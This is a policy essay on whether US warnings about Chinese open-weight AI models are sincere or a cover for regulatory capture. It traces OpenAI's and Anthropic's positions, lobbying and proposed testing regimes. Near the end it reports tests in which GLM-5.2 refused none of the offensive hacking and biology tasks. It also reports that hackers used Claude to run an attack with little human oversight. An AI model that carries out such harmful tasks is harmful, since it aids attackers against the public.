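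The Senate's draft of the next defence act would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Huawei. The ban would also cover derivatives of those models, including compressed versions and merges with other models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

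The administration was considering a milder way to discourage private use. In November three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, Hindustan Times reported. The aim was to reduce reliance on the models without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the proposal had much support. Moolenaar welcomed it, and the Chinese embassy said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

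Such a notice would give customers less information than the committees' bill of materials. Airbnb says it keeps its data with American providers, and another company might send all its data to Beijing, but both could post the same notice about using a Chinese model. Officials could require companies to include where the model runs, which matters more to customers' privacy than where it was developed.

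Companies were already responding, though no rule required them to. Anysphere gave geopolitical risk as its reason for looking at alternatives to Chinese models. Dean Ball had predicted something similar in July, that regulatory uncertainty would make cautious companies back away. Meanwhile, the government was slower to respond. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations. The order Homeland Security signed in July covered only DeepSeek, so it did not require the agency to take the model down.

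## Did China replace catastrophic risk as the pretext?

The accusation that AI companies exaggerate danger to hold back open models is older than R1. In autumn 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Regulatory capture means shaping rules so that they protect the companies they should restrain. LeCun was objecting to warnings that AI could run amok or help start a pandemic or a nuclear war, not to warnings about Chinese companies. Meta was then the leading publisher of open models.

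Two years later, on 14 October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same accusation. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

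That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to run an attack with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder, LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to spread fear and win rules that would shut out open models. The hackers had used a closed American model, so the incident was an odd argument against open ones, although Anthropic could argue that running the servers let it catch them.

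Kimi K3 revived the dispute. On 17 July 2026 Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, warned Axios about controls fuelled by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Two days later he treated Dean Ball's forecast, that regulatory uncertainty would scare companies away from Chinese models, as a confession. The start-ups that wrote to Trump that week said in their letter, quoted by the Atlantic Council, that cutting off models available abroad would "entrench incumbents". LeCun returned to the theme that year in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and took LeCun to mean that the fears were overblown, probably to bring about regulation that would destroy open-source alternatives.

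According to 4o4 AI, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, pointed out that people had called open weights dangerous when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both alarms passed. He thought the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos was "admittedly more nuanced", because hacking is a more concrete threat than disinformation.

These complaints make a stronger case together than separately. Companies that sell closed models have warned against open ones for years, and although their main reason has changed from disinformation to biological weapons to China, the same companies would gain from restrictions. While Meta led in open models, nobody could call the competition foreign. Once Qwen and DeepSeek overtook Llama, the closed-model companies had a new argument that worked far better in Washington than warnings of catastrophe. They needed it because the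 new rivals were much cheaper and both closed-model companies were preparing to go public.

The timing is consistent with both a pretext and a sincere change of emphasis. Someone who sincerely feared Chinese AI had little reason to talk about Chinese open models before 2025, because few people outside China used them. Telling the two explanations apart requires checking whether the companies stopped citing catastrophic risk, whether their proposals would reduce the danger they describe, and whether they accept the same rules themselves.

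### Money and corporate power

A similar complaint, that the dispute is mainly commercial, needs different evidence. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", according to The Decoder. He thought it was mostly about money and market power, with security added. That description applies to Nvidia and Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. It could be true even if the security argument is correct, since a company may care about a real danger mainly because of what it costs the company.

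Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* criticises both the open-weights letter of 24 July and Pacing the Frontier, a letter from four days later in which AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. It argues that both groups of signatories take for granted that public institutions will pay for AI and adopt it while private companies continue to own the most powerful systems. This criticism does not depend on whether the signatories are sincere.

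### The replies

In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, and Amodei published a rebuttal that stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

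Amodei gave a fuller answer in August 2026, after Sacks repeated the charge on the podcast he co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He also said that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this because people still need computing to run them.

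Sacks answered that any new regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected American models to wait in line for approval while China's did not. He also wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". The two sides disagree about which danger is worse, and both could be sincere.

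Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he conceded that large chains probably find it easier to comply. He also noted that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the capture charge more bluntly. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he wrote that people allege capture whenever someone proposes slowing the leading companies, even though such proposals would burden only those companies. He also holds that sufficiently capable open models are unsafe and cannot be made safe, because anyone can remove their restrictions. This applies equally to models from Reflection AI and Moonshot.

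Mowshowitz admitted that models had to become more capable than he had expected before releasing them openly was a serious problem. At the end of July he predicted that open models would probably reach Mythos's level within a year. About two weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. If he is right about the danger, the motives of OpenAI and Anthropic matter much less than their critics think.

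### What the two companies said, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have made different arguments since 2023, and the difference is older than DeepSeek's success.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | Amodei warns the Senate about biological weapons, and asks for model testing and a secure chip supply chain |
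| 2024 | Says developers should test very expensive models for catastrophic risk; opposes SB 1047, the California safety bill | Says the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweigh its costs |
| Early 2025 | Warns that Beijing could manipulate DeepSeek's models; seeks exemption from state safety rules | Reports that R1 answers questions about biological weapons; asks for chip controls and tests of foreign and domestic models |
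| June 2026 | Proposes a national framework with CAISI as the main evaluator | Proposes letting the government block models that fail independent tests |
| July 2026 | Signs the open-weights letter | Declines to sign, and ranks authoritarian AI above misuse as a danger |

### OpenAI: a reason that faded and came back

OpenAI has been open about its commercial reason for keeping models closed. In a March 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) quoted its 2020 explanation for offering GPT-3 only as a hosted service, which said that selling access would pay for research and that controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse. As an example of the safety benefit, the company said that it and Microsoft had recently caught state-linked hackers using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

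OpenAI's 2024 comment does not mention China. The closest it comes is saying that computing power was spreading, including to "countries of concern", and that dangerous abilities would therefore eventually spread too. OpenAI wanted society to prepare by, for example, giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It did not suggest keeping anyone's models out of the country.

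OpenAI proposed that developers test a model for catastrophic risk if it cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. It thought cheaper models were much less likely to be dangerous and should be exempt from the tests, which could use up a large part of a small developer's budget.

By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 was one of those cheaper models. Even if the true cost was ten times the roughly $6 million DeepSeek gave for the V3 training run, R1 would have fallen well below the line. Yet a year after writing the comment, OpenAI told the White House that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure was a significant risk. Its reason had changed from weapons and large cyberattacks in the 2024 comment to manipulation by Beijing in the 2025 submission. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, but the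 earlier reason gave OpenAI no grounds for objecting to R1.

In the same submission, OpenAI sought relief from state rules on catastrophic risk. The charge that China replaced catastrophic risk as the pretext therefore describes OpenAI's position in March 2025 well, but it fits less well before and after that. In August 2024, before R1 had made a Chinese rival famous, OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of what they meant for national security and American competitiveness. OpenAI was then using the competition argument against a safety bill, not against an open model.

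Catastrophic risk then returned. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in August 2025 focused on biological weapons and hacking, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) is largely about frontier safety. The company proposed a national framework based on what state safety laws have in common, although it had asked for protection from such laws the year before. This may be less of a reversal than it looks, since a national framework could also replace the state laws.

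OpenAI's proposals fit the danger better in 2026 than in 2025, but they are mild. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator proposed in OpenAI's blueprint could not stop a company from releasing a model. If a test showed that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, the evaluator could only publish the result or tell officials. That would be weak protection against a catastrophe. It would also do little to shut out open rivals, because a company trying to do that would want a regulator that could block releases. OpenAI seems more interested in avoiding limits on itself than in imposing them on others.

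OpenAI roughly followed its own advice when it released gpt-oss as an open model. In 2024 it wrote that testers should try the changes a malicious person could make to an open model, including fine-tuning, and its researchers did this with gpt-oss before release. The weak points are that OpenAI did not disclose its danger thresholds and partly justified the release by pointing to Chinese models that were already available. No shared rule required it to do more. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practices between developers and countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish a model. The Centre for Future Generations also complains that each release depends on the developer's judgement alone.

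OpenAI's private requests are the hardest part to check because companies that lobby Congress have to disclose their subjects and spending, but not what they asked for. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported talking to lawmakers about copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The copyright lobbying matches its public campaign for fair use, but a meeting about cybersecurity could easily have included a warning about Chinese models. Anonymous accounts of lobbying that summer and OpenAI's careful denials don't settle whether it privately gave lawmakers such warnings.

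### Anthropic: both reasons from the start

Amodei told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He also asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips so that the United States would keep its lead and bad actors would not get the technology. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, and two months later Anthropic asked for those controls and for safety tests. So China did not replace catastrophic risk in Anthropic's case, because Amodei was already concerned about who gets the chips before Chinese models became serious rivals.

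Amodei has made the order of his concerns clearer, though. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, he said his "primary concern" was authoritarian governments building stronger AI than America's and his "secondary concern" was misuse of powerful models. He said that he had held both positions for many years. Although an accuser could read the ranking as a sign that the China argument had taken over, Amodei also argued in the statement that banning American use of Chinese models would help with neither danger, which someone using China as a cover for attacking open rivals would have avoided saying.

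He wrote this after several days of public criticism, when a denial was convenient. But he had already played down the importance of open weights when he spoke to ChinaTalk in February 2025.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic kept talking about risk. The Financial Times counted words in official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic or Amodei. In 2026, five in every 1,000 were about risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The count mixes risk with regulation, so it does not measure concern about catastrophe alone. Some people in the industry blamed Anthropic's warnings for the June order that took Fable and Mythos offline, so even if the warnings were a sales strategy, they may have hurt the business.

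Some critics think Amodei has said too little about open models. In a long essay published in early 2026, he described the extra filters that stop Claude from giving out instructions for biological weapons. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that anyone running an open model can leave such filters out. If Anthropic's main aim were to frighten officials about open models, Amodei would have made that point himself.

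A company can also worry about China because it worries about catastrophic risk. Amodei suggested in early 2025 that a lead over China gives American companies time for safety work. If so, a Chinese company that catches up makes catastrophe more likely, and asking which worry is the real one makes no sense.

### Whether Anthropic's proposals protect its sales

Chip controls fit Amodei's first worry well, because they would limit what China's army can build as well as what Moonshot can sell. They also hurt Anthropic's competitors. These effects cannot be separated, so the proposal is weak evidence of motive either way.

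Concern about catastrophic risk explains Anthropic's campaign against distillation less well, because the campaign directly protects its product. The campaign began in public in February 2026 and was not among the company's main requests to the White House in March 2025, although Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had "consistently advocated" all three of its measures. Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, an opinion piece, goes too far in presenting Anthropic's demands against Chinese companies as proof that it cares more about capture than about beating China, since someone who wants America to stay ahead would also want to stop rivals from copying its models. Critics also call Anthropic an awkward messenger on copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted.

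The government's response to copying has the same weakness. Truth on the Market pointed out that Washington turned to sanctions and trade restrictions to deal with fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, and neither problem depends on whether a model's weights are public.

The charge of regulatory capture is most plausible for mandatory testing. In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. Axios reported that the penalties would depend on a company's global revenue. Amodei's exemptions for small companies answer the complaint that this would crush start-ups, but they don't help developers that could take customers from Anthropic, since an open model good enough to compete with Claude would also be good enough to need a test.

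In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed an ambiguity in the July statement. Amodei supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. Alexander thought Amodei was leaving readers to draw the obvious conclusion. GLM-5.3 has since made the question concrete. If nobody could publish the weights of a model that failed Anthropic's tests, and a model that hacks about as well as Mythos Preview failed, the system would effectively ban the best open models through individual tests.

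Anthropic could answer that it applied the same standard to itself when it limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations and gave up the income from selling it widely. It has released no comparable open model, so the closest test was the June order against Fable and Mythos, which it obeyed but disputed. The company had asked for independent tests under a written law, and the order offered neither, so it would be a little unfair to say that Anthropic likes regulation only in theory. But the episode also shows why Sacks's allies worry about giving officials the power to block models.

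Anthropic's disclosed lobbying matches its public positions. The company spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on subjects that included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the first quarter it had also lobbied on Pentagon purchasing and supply-chain risk, the subjects of its dispute with the Defense Department. It outspent OpenAI in both quarters. The amounts and topics don't show what its lobbyists said about Kimi K3.

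Alexander wrote that most AI safety groups had stayed neutral on open weights, and that he knew of none that had made the issue central to its campaigning, although some critics suspected these groups were behind the push for a ban. He says he is neutral too, and expects governments to react after a smaller disaster.

### The accusers' interests

Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out. LeCun worked for Meta while defending open models against its closed rivals. He left at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that raised €1 billion in a day, according to TechCentral.ie.

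The companies that oppose restrictions have similar reasons. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a service that builds software with other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Forlini also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, so Nvidia may need open models to create future customers. Mowshowitz calls this commoditising the complement, which means making the product that people buy alongside yours as cheap as possible. He also relayed jokes about Nvidia and Microsoft not publishing the source code of their own most valuable software.

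Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Sacks praised Harvey, a legal software start-up that had trained Kimi K3 on legal data and got top results on legal benchmarks at a fraction of the cost of closed models. Harvey's result is a good argument for letting American companies use Chinese weights, and it would still be one if Sacks owned shares in Harvey.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the academic Yoav Artzi complained that self-interest on all sides had co-opted the discussion and kept it shallow. His complaint is fair, but ignoring everyone with something to sell would exclude the companies, which know the most about what their models can do. Axios quoted one critic with a different interest, the computer scientist and former Biden adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worried that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

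### What an interested warning is worth

An argument's truth doesn't depend on who gains from it. Open weights were hard to monitor and impossible to recall both before and after OpenAI had a product to protect. But a warning is weaker evidence of a risk when the company giving it stands to gain.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new open model is dangerous. A closed competitor would warn about it 95 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 80 per cent of the time if it were not, since the warning helps sales in both cases. Its warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 34 per cent. A warning from a tester with nothing to sell, who raises the alarm about 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones, should raise the estimate to about 66 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a warning from Anthropic can be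 sincere and correct and still give an official very little evidence without published tests.

A company's statements deserve more weight when they go against its interest. Anthropic's admission in 2025 that R1 had no directly dangerous abilities went against its interest. Z.ai's admission that GLM-5.3 was good enough at hacking to hold back for two weeks is harder to interpret, because a company also benefits from sounding powerful.

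By 2026 officials no longer had to rely on competitors for evidence about Chinese models. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had measured how well the models hack, although CAISI belongs to an administration that wants American AI to win. SaferAI, a non-profit that sells no models, tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it.

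This gives the catastrophic-risk argument better support than it had in 2023, and that support comes from people who would not profit if GLM-5.2 disappeared. It does not support the argument that a model is dangerous because it is Chinese.
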